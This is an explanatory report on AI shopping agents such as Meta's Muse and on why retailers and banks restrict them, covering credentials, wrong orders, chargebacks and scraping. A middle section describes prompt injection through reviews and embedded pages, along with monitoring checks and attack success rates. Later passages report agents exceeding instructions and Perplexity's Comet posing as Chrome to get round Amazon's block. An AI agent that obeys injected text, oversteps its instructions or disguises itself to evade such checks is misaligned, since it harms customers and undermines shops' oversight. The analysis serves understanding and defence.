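| Password | Sign in anywhere, order with saved cards, lock the owner out, try the same password on other sites | A new password, or a code sent to the owner's phone at sign-in |
| Stored session | Act as the customer without the password, though many sites ask for it again before a change to security settings | The session expires, or the customer signs out on all devices |
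| Limited token | Only what the token permits, such as reading past orders | The token expires, or the customer or retailer revokes it |
| Single-use card number | Pay once, at most | The card stops working after one purchase |

Muse uses the last of these at shops that don't accept Link. Stripe limits each card to the purchase the customer approved, so a stolen one is of little use to a thief. But the card protects only the payment, and Muse may still need a password to log in to the customer's account. A thief with that password could use the cards the customer has saved with the shop.

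An agent company with millions of customers is also an attractive target for hackers. Meta gives each customer's Muse a separate virtual machine, an isolated computer in the cloud, and stores the credentials there. Breaking into one machine shouldn't give a hacker access to the others, although a flaw in the software they share might.

Shops generally tolerate browsers and password managers that store passwords. A shopping agent stores them too, but it also signs in and acts by itself, often while the customer is doing something else.

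### Amazon's "capture" and Meta's "without seeing"

Amazon's complaint and Meta's assurance that Muse uses stored credentials "without seeing them" can both be true. Meta came close to confirming Amazon's allegation in its launch announcement, which said the stored credentials include passwords that people type into Muse's browser themselves. A customer who takes over the browser to type an Amazon password might reasonably assume that only Amazon receives it, but by Meta's account, Muse also saves it in its secure storage.

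For Meta's claim to hold as well, some software has to keep the password from reaching the AI model. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that Muse uses surrogate tokens and encrypted vaults instead of raw credentials. Presumably the browser puts the typed password in the vault and gives the model a placeholder. To sign in, the model enters the placeholder, and the software swaps in the real password on the way to Amazon, so the model never processes the password itself.

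This works only if the password can't reach the model another way. A customer might paste it into the chat, for example, or click "show password" just before the browser takes a screenshot for the model. Meta's assurance covers any credentials people share, so Meta presumably has a way to catch these cases, but an independent test would be better evidence than Meta's description of its own design.

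If "Muse" refers only to the AI model, Meta could still be able to see a password that Muse can't. Meta said in September that it would introduce a Confidential VM later in the year, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". This suggests that Meta could, at least technically, access the version it launched. Meta's staff still might not be able to read passwords, because the vault may have additional encryption of its own.

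Amazon sees only what reaches its site. If Muse signed in again when the customer was clearly absent, Amazon could infer that Muse had kept something, but it might not know whether that was a password or a session. "Seemingly capturing" may therefore be the most Amazon could honestly claim.

Keeping the password from the model prevents an attacker from tricking the model into revealing it. It does much less to prevent misuse of the account, because once Muse has signed in, it can place orders and open the customer's saved addresses without knowing the password.

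### How a web page can misdirect an agent

Prompt injection is the main way to make a legitimate agent act against its customer. An AI model receives the customer's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of input. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that large language models cannot reliably distinguish data from instructions. The model may therefore mistake an attacker's text for part of its task, and the browser will act on it with whatever access the customer has given the browser.

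Hostile text can also appear on legitimate websites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls such text the primary new threat to all browsers with agents, and lists user reviews and content embedded from other sites among the places where it can appear. Both are common on shopping sites. Amazon could remove hostile reviews from its own pages, but a retailer that admits agents is also exposed to pages it doesn't control, because an agent comparing prices may read a hostile page at one shop while signed in at another.

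Meta also warned in October 2025, before it launched Muse, that a successful attack can extract private data or force an agent to act on a user's behalf. It proposed a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two, under which an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three things: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and the power to change something or send data out. A shopping agent that reads reviews, signs in to an account and places an order has all three. Under Meta's rule, Muse therefore needs supervision from a person who approves its actions or some other reliable check.

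Muse's approval requests provide some of that supervision, and Sentinel provides an automated check. SiliconANGLE, summarising Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), reports that Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises each outgoing action. Axios reports that it can also block actions. Sentinel should work well against an attempt to send an address book to a stranger's server, but it may work less well against a changed delivery address at a shop where the customer has already allowed Muse to buy, because the change goes to the same shop as the legitimate order. Customers can also read a full record of Muse's actions, but few will study it after a routine purchase.

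### How often the attacks succeed

The clearest figure comes from Anthropic's November 2025 test of its Claude browser extension, in which about 1% of attacks succeeded against a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, with new safeguards. The automated attacker tried and combined techniques already known to work, adapted as it went, and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic compared this setup with the one it had originally launched and found that the new safeguards made all its models substantially safer. It still called the 1% a "meaningful risk" and said that no browser agent was immune.

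The 1% figure could understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying, because Anthropic counted successes as a share of all the attacks the model encountered. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, since a model that resists one attack will tend to resist similar ones, but it is still higher than 1%.

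Most web pages, however, contain no attack. Muse had roughly 2.5 million shoppers by late October. If one in a thousand encountered an attack as effective as Anthropic's, and Muse resisted as well as Claude did, about 25 shoppers' agents would follow the attacker's instructions. The one-in-a-thousand rate is a guess, and many of those 25 shoppers might lose nothing from their shop accounts.

Muse may also be easier to trick than Claude was. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* acknowledges that Muse Spark, from the model family behind Muse at launch, is susceptible to prompt injection when it works as an agent. Mathrubhumi reports that attacks occasionally got past the guardrails in tests before the launch. "Occasionally" could mean one attack in ten or one in a thousand, so we can't compare it with Anthropic's 1%.

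Meta red-teamed Muse Spark 1.1, a version from July 2026, by having testers play the attacker and try both prompt injection and direct misuse. Tests of a model alone leave out Sentinel, which might stop an action the model was fooled into attempting. They also go out of date quickly. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta had newer models by mid-October. Results for Muse Spark may therefore not describe the agent people used on Black Friday. The same goes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was a year old by then.

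### Flaws, overreach and actual theft

There is more evidence that shopping agents are vulnerable than that they have harmed customers. An outside researcher found a security flaw in Muse within weeks of its launch, and Meta responded with clearer safety warnings, according to *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (The News International, 2026). On a security podcast in early October, Eston discussed "a reported token-theft flaw", which may be the same one (*Meta Muse*, 2026). A flaw of this kind could let an attacker use a connected service without the password. The researcher's finding shows that Muse's protections had at least one gap, but it doesn't show that a thief has used it.

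CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes an October Axios report that major US banks were detecting activity by agents they had not vetted. Many of the customers involved had given an agent their username and password. Axios also reported that some agents may have gone beyond their customers' instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Even if the reports are right, an agent exceeding its instructions is a mistake that need not involve a thief.

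*You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a campaign in which three open-source AI agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. The criminals ran those agents themselves, so a ban on Muse would not have stopped them.

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a shop account through a customer's own shopping agent, but that isn't strong evidence that no such theft has happened. Muse was less than three months old on Black Friday, and a victim whose password leaked from an agent company would probably see an ordinary account takeover and not know where the thief got the password.

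### What the retailer can and can't tell

A retailer can't tell from a click what a customer wants. If a hostile page tricks an agent into ordering a second pair of boots, the shop receives the same requests as it would for an order the customer wanted.

But retailers already have this problem with people. A thief who signs in with a stolen password also looks like the customer, and shops respond by adding checks to risky actions, such as sending a code to the customer's phone before an order goes to a new address, rather than banning sign-ins. Similar checks can work with agents. Internetua, a Ukrainian news site summarising an Engadget article, reports that a compatible agent on Shopify can submit an order once the buyer has confirmed it, but control returns to the buyer if the checkout requires further proof of identity. This helps only if the agent can't pass the check itself, and an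 agent that can read the customer's email could probably pick up an emailed code.

A block also does little to protect passwords that an agent company already holds. After 20 September, Muse could no longer use a stored Amazon password at Amazon, but anyone who stole that password could still sign in from their own computer. To prevent that, Amazon would have to make the affected customers choose new passwords. The block mainly keeps new passwords from reaching Meta, which is somewhat useful because Muse was gaining users fast.

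### The banks' objection

JPMorgan Chase also objected to shared passwords, in more detail than Amazon. On the bank's earnings call on 13 October, its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said some agents used shared credentials and read information off the screen to move money. He called these methods unsafe and said the bank tried to block them, Internetua reports. He also warned customers that they might be liable for what an agent did with their credentials.

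Both practices give an agent more access than it needs. Software that signs in with the customer's password to read a balance can usually also reach the transfer page, and the bank can't easily restrict it to one or the other. An unwanted transfer is also more serious than an unwanted shop order, because a customer can return groceries but may never recover money sent to a stranger.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on the same call that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent". The policy a spokesperson described to Hong is narrower. The bank turns away agents that obtain customers' banking credentials, but supports data sharing through open banking providers, companies that pass on account data with the customer's permission. Muse already connects to one such provider, Plaid, through which people can share balances and transactions. The access JPMorgan supports is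 for sharing data, not for moving money.

A month later JPMorgan went further, blocking agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers had given the agent the card number, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). The account-access argument explains this block less well, because a card number doesn't give access to a bank account. Other banks evidently saw the risk differently, since agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Stripe was also getting agents' purchases through with one-time virtual cards, although merchants complained that these cost them more to accept.

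American Express let some cardholders pay through ChatGPT Wallet in November and began extending this to more of them in early December, Apetrei (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*. The agent finds products and prepares the order, but the cardholder can check the final cart and must confirm each purchase. Scalable Capital, a German bank, set similar limits when it opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. Customers had to approve every trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money, according to Hong.

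Even in banking, where a stolen login can do far more damage than in shopping, some companies let agents in without letting them do everything the customer can. Amazon bars all outside agents, including any that would never hold a password. Its complaint about stored credentials is reasonable, and Meta's own description of Muse largely supports it, but it justifies a much narrower rule than Amazon's.

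## What goes wrong when an agent places the order, and who pays?

When an agent shops badly, the first person to lose money is usually its own customer. The shop loses money if the customer sends the goods back or persuades a bank that nobody authorised the order. Complaints about automated ordering cover at least four problems:

- The agent buys the wrong product.
- Software holds or buys up stock that other customers want.
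- An order goes through that the customer never authorised.
- The customer authorised the order but later disputes it as fraud.

Blocking every agent would reduce all four problems on a retailer's own site, but retailers already deal with them when people shop for themselves. The case for a block therefore depends on how much worse agents make these problems.

### How often agents buy the wrong thing

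In November, Visa (2026) published a benchmark that tested 22 AI models from 12 developers on 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a TV, a laptop or a personal care appliance. Each model tried each task three times, for 990 runs in total.

The customer in these tasks is vague at first. In one task, the customer wants a new TV, mentions a brand that a relative recommended and says they have a membership with a supplier. The model has to ask questions to learn that they also have a budget, play games and want to watch family videos in a particular format. It passes only if it uncovers every requirement and then makes the right decision, which is sometimes to buy nothing.

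The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and 54% of the failed runs ended in a purchase, so about 23% of all runs (229 of 990) were failures that ended in a purchase. A week later, Visa announced slightly different figures in Taiwan, 43.4% and 53% (蘇 (2026), in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*), which also give 23%.

The models bought the wrong product in at most 23% of runs in this test. That figure includes every failed run that ended in a purchase, and some of those purchases may have suited the customer, because a model that picks the right TV without asking enough questions still fails. The other failed runs ended with no purchase, which would waste a shopper's time but not their money.

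Results also varied widely between models. Each model had 45 runs, of which the best passed 37 and the worst 13. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse scored highest. Muse placed about half of all agent orders around Black Friday on Forter's network, so the agents people were using were probably better than the average across models suggests. If Muse's failures ended in a purchase as often as the other models' did, about one in ten of its runs ended in a doubtful purchase.

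The models were inconsistent, passing all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time. They passed 57.2% of runs overall, so about 40% of the passes came from a model that failed the same task on another try. A shopper whose agent chose well last month therefore can't be confident it will do so again.

Real orders are easier than the test in some ways. Many shoppers know exactly what they want, like the person asking for size 42 walking boots under $150, and many agents show them the order before paying. But Visa's benchmark doesn't yet cover checkout, payment or order placement, so it would miss an agent that chooses the right boots and then clicks on the wrong size. It also needs a human baseline, because people buy unsuitable TVs too. Visa invites the public to try the benchmark, but its announcement gives no human pass rate.

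Visa has a commercial interest here because it sells services meant to make agents' purchases more trustworthy. Still, it says the results don't show that agents are unready for commerce.

When a customer receives the wrong product, the retailer's cost is mostly that of the return. It pays for postage and handling, and can no longer sell the product as new. Agents would add to that cost only if customers who use them returned more than other customers do. The benchmark makes this plausible, particularly for complicated products, but a test of AI models can't measure return rates.

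### Holding stock without buying it

The RealReal sells mostly one-of-a-kind second-hand items. When a customer puts one in a cart, the site reserves it for that customer for 20 minutes. In October Mia Sato, a reporter for The Verge, used Muse to get round the time limit.

Sato told Muse to put the ten newest listings from one brand in the cart, and to add them again whenever the holds expired. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) reports that this kept the ten items from other shoppers for much of the day, with only brief gaps between holds. Sato bought none of them and ended the test herself.

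A person could hold items this way without an agent, but few would bother. Holding ten items for eight hours takes 24 rounds, or 240 additions to the cart. With Muse it took one instruction, since a hold doesn't need the shopper's approval.

Muse was following Sato's instructions, so this was a customer misusing an agent, not an agent malfunctioning. The test showed how an agent could make shopping worse for people who don't use one, as Yildirim (2026) points out in *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents*, although it didn't show that anyone missed out on a handbag they wanted. The risk to those shoppers gives a retailer a better reason to step in than a wrong order does, since the person who receives the wrong TV at least chose to use the agent.

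The RealReal's chief technology officer, Luke Friang, told The Verge for the original article that outside agents could continue to browse, use accounts and interact with the marketplace, while the company kept its defences against harmful automation. But within days, by 27 October, the company was saying it would make it harder for agents to log in, fill carts and check out, according to Yildirim.

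Only the restriction on carts deals directly with the problem Sato found. Tougher logins and checkouts also affect customers who want to buy something. Limiting how often one account can hold the same item would be a narrower fix, and it would stop both Muse and a persistent human shopper. The company evidently had no objection to AI shopping in general, since it had opened its own AI tool, Ask TRR, to all 45 million members on 8 October, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026).

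Buying up stock with Muse is harder than holding it, because the shopper has to approve each purchase. Resellers who want to buy all the stock in a product launch are better off using their own bots, which don't need that approval. Thales has already found such bots hoarding stock.

### Fake shops and fake deals

An agent can also choose the right product but buy it from a scammer's fake store. CBS News warned just before Black Friday that scammers were using AI to copy real online stores, and that shopping agents often couldn't tell the copies from the originals. The data company Spokeo had found 65 such copies, imitating 60 brands, by 15 November, according to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026). One copy, at converseshop.us.com, imitated Converse, whose real shop is at converse.com.

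Much of the evidence that these sites fool AI comes from chatbots answering questions. Podqi, a company that looks for counterfeits and other infringements, asked three chatbots questions about some 151 brands, such as where to buy them and whether they had regional websites. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4% (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, about one answer in 20 recommended a risky site.

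Focal News reports Podqi's figure as more than 18% of answers, which can't be an average of 15, 8 and 4. It may include every site an answer drew on, not just those the shopper saw. Both versions of the figure measure recommendations. An agent might reach a fake shop through one, but neither version measures how often it would pay there.

In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) tested nine AI models on a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. They bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time. Claude Opus never bought it, so the other eight averaged about 42% if all the models made the same number of trips. That is alarming for a deal meant to be obviously fake, but Claude Opus's result suggests that developers can fix the problem.

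When an agent buys from a fake shop, the shopper loses the money, and the brand the shop copies loses a sale and may get the complaints. Blocking agents from a retailer's own site prevents neither loss. Asking the shopper to approve the order may not help much, because someone who has left the search to an agent sees a familiar logo and a good price. A single-use card, however, limits the damage to one payment.

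### Screening orders when no person is clicking

Bot detection separates programs from people. Fraud screening comes later, at checkout, and estimates the likelihood that the cardholder didn't agree to the purchase. The software may check how old the account is and whether the customer has used the device and delivery address before. It may also check behaviour, such as whether the buyer typed or pasted the card number and how long they spent reading about the product. It combines these signs into a score, which the shop uses to accept the order, refuse it or send it to an employee for review.

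An agent removes many of the signs that reassure a shop that an order is genuine, such as hesitating between colours or mistyping a postcode. A cloud agent's shared IP address and one-time card don't help either. Other signs remain, such as the delivery address. An order for boots going to the address where the customer has received parcels for six years is probably genuine, even if an agent placed it, because a thief would normally have them sent elsewhere.

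The shop can mistakenly accept a thief's order or turn away a real customer. Suppose the boots sell for $200 and cost the shop $140. A genuine order earns $60, while a fraudulent one loses the $140 of stock and perhaps $20 in bank fees. Accepting agent orders is profitable as long as fewer than about 27% of them are fraudulent. If half of the real customers whose agents are refused would buy the boots themselves, the break-even point falls to about 16%. These prices are invented, and a shop with thin margins would have to be much stricter, but fraud would need to be very common among agent orders before refusing them all made financial sense.

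Card networks also penalise shops whose dispute rates stay high, so shops have reason to refuse orders well before the break-even point. But agents placed at most about 0.4% of orders around Black Friday. Even if one in ten of those had been fraudulent, they would have added only 0.04 percentage points to the overall dispute rate. The increase would be larger for a shop that got an unusually high share of its orders from agents.

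The best evidence would compare the rates of fraud and disputes on agent orders with those on similar orders that people placed themselves. Counts of agent orders can't provide this comparison, and neither can tests like Visa's. Amazon would be well placed to make it for the 12 days when Muse could use its site, although many disputes take longer than that to arrive. None of Amazon's three complaints about Muse concerned fraudulent orders or chargebacks.

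### How a chargeback moves the cost

A chargeback starts when a customer tells their bank that they didn't make a purchase, or that the goods never came. If the bank accepts the claim, it refunds the customer and recovers the money from the shop through the shop's bank. By then the shop has often sent the goods, so it loses both the stock and the payment.

A shop can contest a customer's claim that they never placed an order, but its evidence is weaker when an agent was involved. A sign-in from the customer's usual phone is good evidence against this claim, but an agent's sign-in may come from a Meta server. The most useful records are then the customer's message asking for the item and the tap approving the order. The agent company holds both, and the shop may have no way to get them.

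A dishonest customer who regrets a purchase can keep the goods and tell the bank that the agent acted without approval. The bank can't dismiss the claim, because agents do sometimes act without approval, and an honest customer has to make the same claim when that happens.

In June, Fortune (2026) reported that banks were concerned about fraud claims when an agent uses a customer's card. It listed overspending, wrong items and customers who deny having authorised a purchase among the possible problems. In response, Visa planned spending limits, approval steps and a list of approved merchants. Each would help prevent bad orders, and a recorded approval could also help settle disputes about them.

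Visa's Forestell said the company would apply essentially the same dispute rules to orders placed by agents as to any other transaction. Under those rules, the outcome depends on whether the customer intended to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Forestell did not rule out changes in some cases.

### One wrong order for $200

Suppose a customer asks Muse for a $200 monitor that can charge a laptop through its cable, and Muse orders one from Best Buy that can't. Muse can't pay for that mistake, so someone else has to.

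Best Buy's terms make the customer responsible for some of what an agent does. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, an update in late September requires customers who authorise an agent to make sure that it identifies itself, follows Best Buy's guidelines, and doesn't imitate a human or get round security checks. Few shoppers could check any of this. If Best Buy takes the same view of orders, the monitor would count as the customer's own purchase.

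In the simplest case, the customer returns the item and gets the $200 back, and Best Buy has an open box to sell at a discount. If the return fails, perhaps because the customer noticed too late, the next step is to dispute the charge with the bank. The table applies Visa's two questions to several versions of the order. The last column is a judgement about the likely result, because banks decide disputes case by case.

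| What happened | Did the customer intend it? | Did the shop process it correctly? | Who probably loses the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer approved the monitor without noticing the missing feature | Yes | Yes | The customer |
| Muse ordered the monitor without asking | They wanted a monitor, but hadn't agreed to this one | Yes | Unclear |
| A thief placed the order through the customer's agent | No | Yes | The shop, or the bank that issued the card |
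| The customer approved the monitor, kept it and denied ordering it | Yes | Yes | The shop, if it can't prove the approval |
| The monitor came from a fake shop and never arrived | They intended to buy from the real shop | No | The fake shop, or a bank if the scammer has already taken the money |

The order that Muse placed without asking is the hardest to settle. The shop did nothing wrong, and the customer did want a monitor. Under US law, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, but use by someone with the cardholder's actual or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. A customer who gave Muse a card and told it to shop may have given it that authority, even if Muse didn't check with them before ordering.

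It seems fairest for the agent company to pay, since only it could have prevented the error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that companies can't shift liability to the AI agent, and that the company offering a shopping assistant could bear the risk. It adds that companies can manage that risk using agency law, which covers people who act for others. A shopper is unlikely to take Meta to court over a monitor. A promise to pay, like Musk's for Grok Bot, is more useful, though he made it in a post on X, which is a weak basis for a claim.

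Some agents' payment arrangements do more to prevent a bad order than to compensate for one. When a shopper pays with American Express in ChatGPT Wallet, the confirmation step gives them a chance to notice that the monitor lacks the feature they wanted. It also protects the shop, because the shopper can less easily claim later that nobody authorised the order. Stripe's single-use card wouldn't stop Muse from spending the approved $200 on the wrong monitor.

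Neither merchants nor consumers consider it settled who pays. In Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), 44% of merchants wanted strong protection against unauthorised transactions, and 28% of consumers looked for a clear statement of who is liable.

eBay's ban on agent orders that no human has reviewed fits this problem better than Amazon's ban on all outside agents. It is aimed at the orders that are most likely to be wrong and hardest to settle afterwards, and it leaves room for an agent that finds a watch and lets its owner decide. But to enforce the rule on its ordinary pages, eBay would need proof of the review from the agent company.

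## Why do retailers object to scraping and to agents that do not identify themselves?

Retailers complain that agents scrape their sites and that agents visit without identifying themselves. An agent can do one without the other. A price-tracking bot can scrape a site while identifying itself in every request, and an undeclared agent may read only three pages before buying a pair of boots. Scraping mostly threatens a retailer's data and prices. The complaint about identification has more to do with security, but it is much weaker when the retailer would block the agent even if it identified itself.

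### From a few pages to a whole catalogue

Scraping is automated data collection, and it varies widely in scale. It includes an agent reading ten pages about boots for one customer and a company copying every listing on eBay. Monitoring falls somewhere between the two and involves a program returning to the same pages every day, or every few minutes, to check for changes.

The companies that run bots already use separate ones for some of these jobs. OpenAI has one bot that collects training material and another, ChatGPT-User, that fetches pages when someone asks a question, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025). Meta and Amazon also list separate bots for the two purposes.

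The load on a shop's servers grows in proportion to the number of pages read. The digital rights group EFF considers scrapers often beneficial but acknowledges that careless ones can raise hosting costs, slow a site down and even knock it offline. Reading every listing once a day in a catalogue the size of Shopify's, about a billion listings, would take about 11,600 page loads a second. An agent that reads 50 listings a day for one customer adds almost no load, but agents doing the same for a million customers would load about 580 pages a second, mostly without buying anything. Muse had far more than a million users by late October, so a retailer could reasonably worry about this in advance, although Amazon didn't mention server load when it blocked Muse.

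Copied listings can hurt a shop even when scraping puts very little load on its servers. Another site can republish the shop's photos and descriptions, attract its customers and earn advertising money from them. Copies also go out of date. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has complained that many shopping agents give wrong prices, delivery times and stock levels, Modern Retail reports. A customer whose agent quoted $80 for boots may well blame the shop when they cost $95.

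Price tracking requires collecting only a shop's prices. A rival that checks them every hour can undercut the shop within the hour, and the shop then has to match the new price or lose sales. When Amazon barred more AI bots in August 2025, Modern Retail (2025) listed price monitoring as one thing outside AI tools might do on the site. But shoppers usually gain from price competition, and retailers commonly track each other's prices.

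Bulk collection for resale or model training has a more lasting effect because the retailer can't take the data back. Buyers can make more copies of a resold database, and developers can't easily remove one shop's listings from a model they have already trained. The retailer also loses the chance to charge for access.

### A daily digest of watches

One eBay user's Muse agent compiled a daily digest of watches. Apetrei reports that each digest contained links to the listings, prices, shipping details and notes on condition or style. It is hard to say whether this was scraping. Each day's visit was much like an ordinary search, but over several weeks the agent was monitoring eBay's prices and copying a small catalogue for one user.

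The digest probably did eBay no harm. Its links led back to eBay, where the reader would have had to buy the watch, and eBay itself emails users about new listings that match a saved search. But a rival tracking watch prices might have read many of the same pages, and eBay can't tell from a request how the visitor will use the page.

The user's request is best described as repeated monitoring for one shopper. Whether it was also bulk collection depends on what Meta did with the pages afterwards. If Meta discarded them once the digest was ready, it was only monitoring. If Meta kept them and pooled them with pages that other users' agents had read, the pages from thousands of digests could form a large, regularly updated copy of eBay's catalogue, even though no customer had asked for one. Gruber (2026), in *Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant*, suspects that Amazon has a similar worry and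 won't let Meta's software crawl its store and build up data on purchases.

Meta's description of its user-requested bot gives retailers some reason to ask how their content is used. Meta says the bot fetches individual links for users but also supports work such as evaluating and improving AI agents. Amazon says its equivalent, Amzn-User, does not collect material for training generative AI. Meta's list of bots doesn't mention Muse, so it is unclear what happened to the watch listings.

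eBay's policy doesn't settle the matter either. It permits some agent-assisted navigation and forbids unauthorised scraping, and the digest was arguably both. A daily limit on how many listings an agent may read for one customer would allow the digest and still stop a bulk scraper, though eBay would need a promise from Meta to rule out pooling. Blocking Muse may even have helped worse scrapers. Unless eBay had licensed the outside sites that Muse turned to instead, they had presumably copied far more than one person's watches.

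### What a shop can observe

To limit an agent, a shop first has to recognise it by its declared name, network address or behaviour, any of which can be misleading.

Software makers can choose any name for their software to declare. In the 1990s, some websites sent their better pages only to Netscape's browser, which declared the name "Mozilla". Rival browsers copied the name to get those pages, and nearly every browser still uses it. A name can also mislead without any intent to deceive, because several browsers share most of their code with Google's Chrome and declare almost the same name.

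Sites still rely on bots' names in robots.txt, a public file that lists the pages each bot may visit. Compliance is voluntary, and EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that Amazon's entries are not legally binding. The file is even less useful against an agent that does not declare a name. According to Manic's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026), Amazon had no name for Muse to list, so it fell back on its Conditions of Use.

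A bot's network address is harder to fake than its name, because the site sends its reply to that address. Meta advises sites that want to admit its link-preview bot to check for either its name or its addresses, and describes the addresses as more secure. But an address reveals little about a request's purpose. A request from a Meta data centre could be from an agent buying boots or a bot collecting training data.

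Behaviour is probably the easiest of the three to misread. In early October eBay told Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer, that someone might have accessed his account without permission, because more than 20 new listings had appeared suspiciously fast. eBay removed the listings, reset his password and locked the account. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026) reports that Wennerberg had spent that week experimenting with an AI assistant called Instinct, so the activity eBay flagged was the assistant's.

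eBay's mistake was understandable, since a thief using a stolen account to sell fake goods would also work fast. But a criminal can program a bot to pause between pages and move the mouse unevenly. Checks on behaviour may therefore catch an honest agent that makes no effort to look human, and miss a criminal's bot that does.

### The case for making agents declare themselves

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, sent to Perplexity in October 2025, Amazon's lawyer argued that when agents identify themselves openly, a site can monitor them and restrict conduct that spoils the shopping experience or puts customers' data at risk (Kaba, 2025). Openness also makes it easier for the site and the agent company to discuss problems.

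If Instinct had declared itself in Wennerberg's case, eBay could have asked him to confirm the listings before it deleted them. Likewise, after a researcher found a security flaw in Muse, shops could have suspended only that agent until Meta fixed it. When a shop can't recognise an agent, it has to either accept the risk or tighten its checks on everyone, including people who browse quickly.

If agents identified themselves, a shop could also measure how often each agent's orders end in fraud or a return, and relax or tighten its checks accordingly.

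A shop can sometimes block an undeclared agent, as Amazon did with Muse. Concealment mainly makes blocking slower and more expensive. Amazon accuses Perplexity's agent, Comet, of posing as Chrome. According to Kaba, Perplexity got round a block on Comet in less than 24 hours, and Amazon then had to trace the agent again. Declarations matter most for agents like Comet, which run on customers' own computers and so have ordinary household IP addresses.

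### Why an agent company might stay silent

An agent that identifies itself may be easier to block. ChatGPT-User gives its name and fetches pages when someone asks a question, yet Amazon disallowed it in its robots.txt file in November 2025. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing* notes that, if Amazon's statement is true, Perplexity could identify Comet and start shopping, but that this would be risky.

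If a shop refuses every outside agent, only agents that conceal their identity have any chance of getting in. The rule therefore rewards companies for hiding their agents. It also leaves the shop knowing less about its visitors, which defeats the rule's security purpose.

This is a strong argument against Amazon's policy but a weaker one against shops that admit some agents. Walmart lets in agents it has approved, which gives an agent company a reason to identify its agents there. Amazon might eventually offer the same incentive. According to Modern Retail, Jassy said in autumn 2025 that Amazon was talking to agent companies and expected to find ways to partner with them, but a year later Amazon still barred all outside agents.

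Perplexity denies that agents must identify themselves to shops. In a November 2025 post, which Sneos (2025) reproduced, it argued that an assistant must be "indistinguishable from you" and visits a site with its user's credentials, permissions and rights. On this view, the customer has already authorised the visit, and a shop has no right to treat customers differently because of the AI they choose. Perplexity also cites privacy. Identifying the agent does tell the shop something about the customer, and the shop could in principle use this to show agents higher prices.

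Gruber similarly argues that if someone hired a personal assistant to buy things on Amazon, Amazon seemingly couldn't stop the assistant. The comparison is fair for a single pair of boots but less convincing for millions of customers, because a personal assistant works for a few people at human speed, while Meta runs every copy of Muse and may be able to learn from what they all read. The customer's permission also only allows the agent to act for the customer, and the shop can still object to the agent.

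Amazon relies on part of Perplexity's argument when its own bot, Amzn-User, visits other companies' sites. The bot fetches live information when, for example, someone asks Alexa a question. Amazon says the bot might not follow every robots.txt instruction because a user can initiate these visits. Amazon identifies its bot, as it wants Meta to do, but doesn't promise to respect every site's decision about whether to take part. Looking up an answer is less intrusive, though, than signing in to an account and spending money.

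### What a declaration would prove

Even if Muse began identifying itself on every visit, with a cryptographic signature that let a shop verify it was Meta's agent, the shop wouldn't know whether the account holder had sent it, because a thief with a stolen password can use the real Muse. The shop also wouldn't know whether a hostile web page had misdirected the agent, or whether Meta kept copies of what the agent read.

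An agent that does not identify itself is not necessarily dangerous. Muse's protections for passwords work equally well whether or not Amazon knows that Muse is visiting. A verified name mainly gives the shop a company to contact when something goes wrong and a way to judge that company's agents by their past behavior.

### Security, property or competition?

| Harm | Mainly a matter of | Why |
|---|---|---|
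| Overloaded servers | Security | Customers can't use the site, whatever the scraper's purpose |
| Copied photos and descriptions | Property | The loss falls on whoever owns them, often the seller on eBay |
| Price tracking | Competition | Rivals undercut the shop using prices that anyone can see |
| Model training without permission | Property and competition | The retailer loses control of its data, and the model may power a rival shopping service |
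| Collection of order histories or addresses | Security | The data is private to the customer |
| Agents the shop can't recognise | Security, if the shop admits safe agents | The shop can't match its checks to the risk |

Scammers can use copied listings to build fake stores, which is a security problem, but they have their own tools and don't need Muse. eBay's spokesperson cited unauthorised scraping and model training as grounds for restricting agents, and these are mostly concerns about property and competition. If they are why eBay blocked the watch digest, it was protecting its listings more than its customers' accounts.

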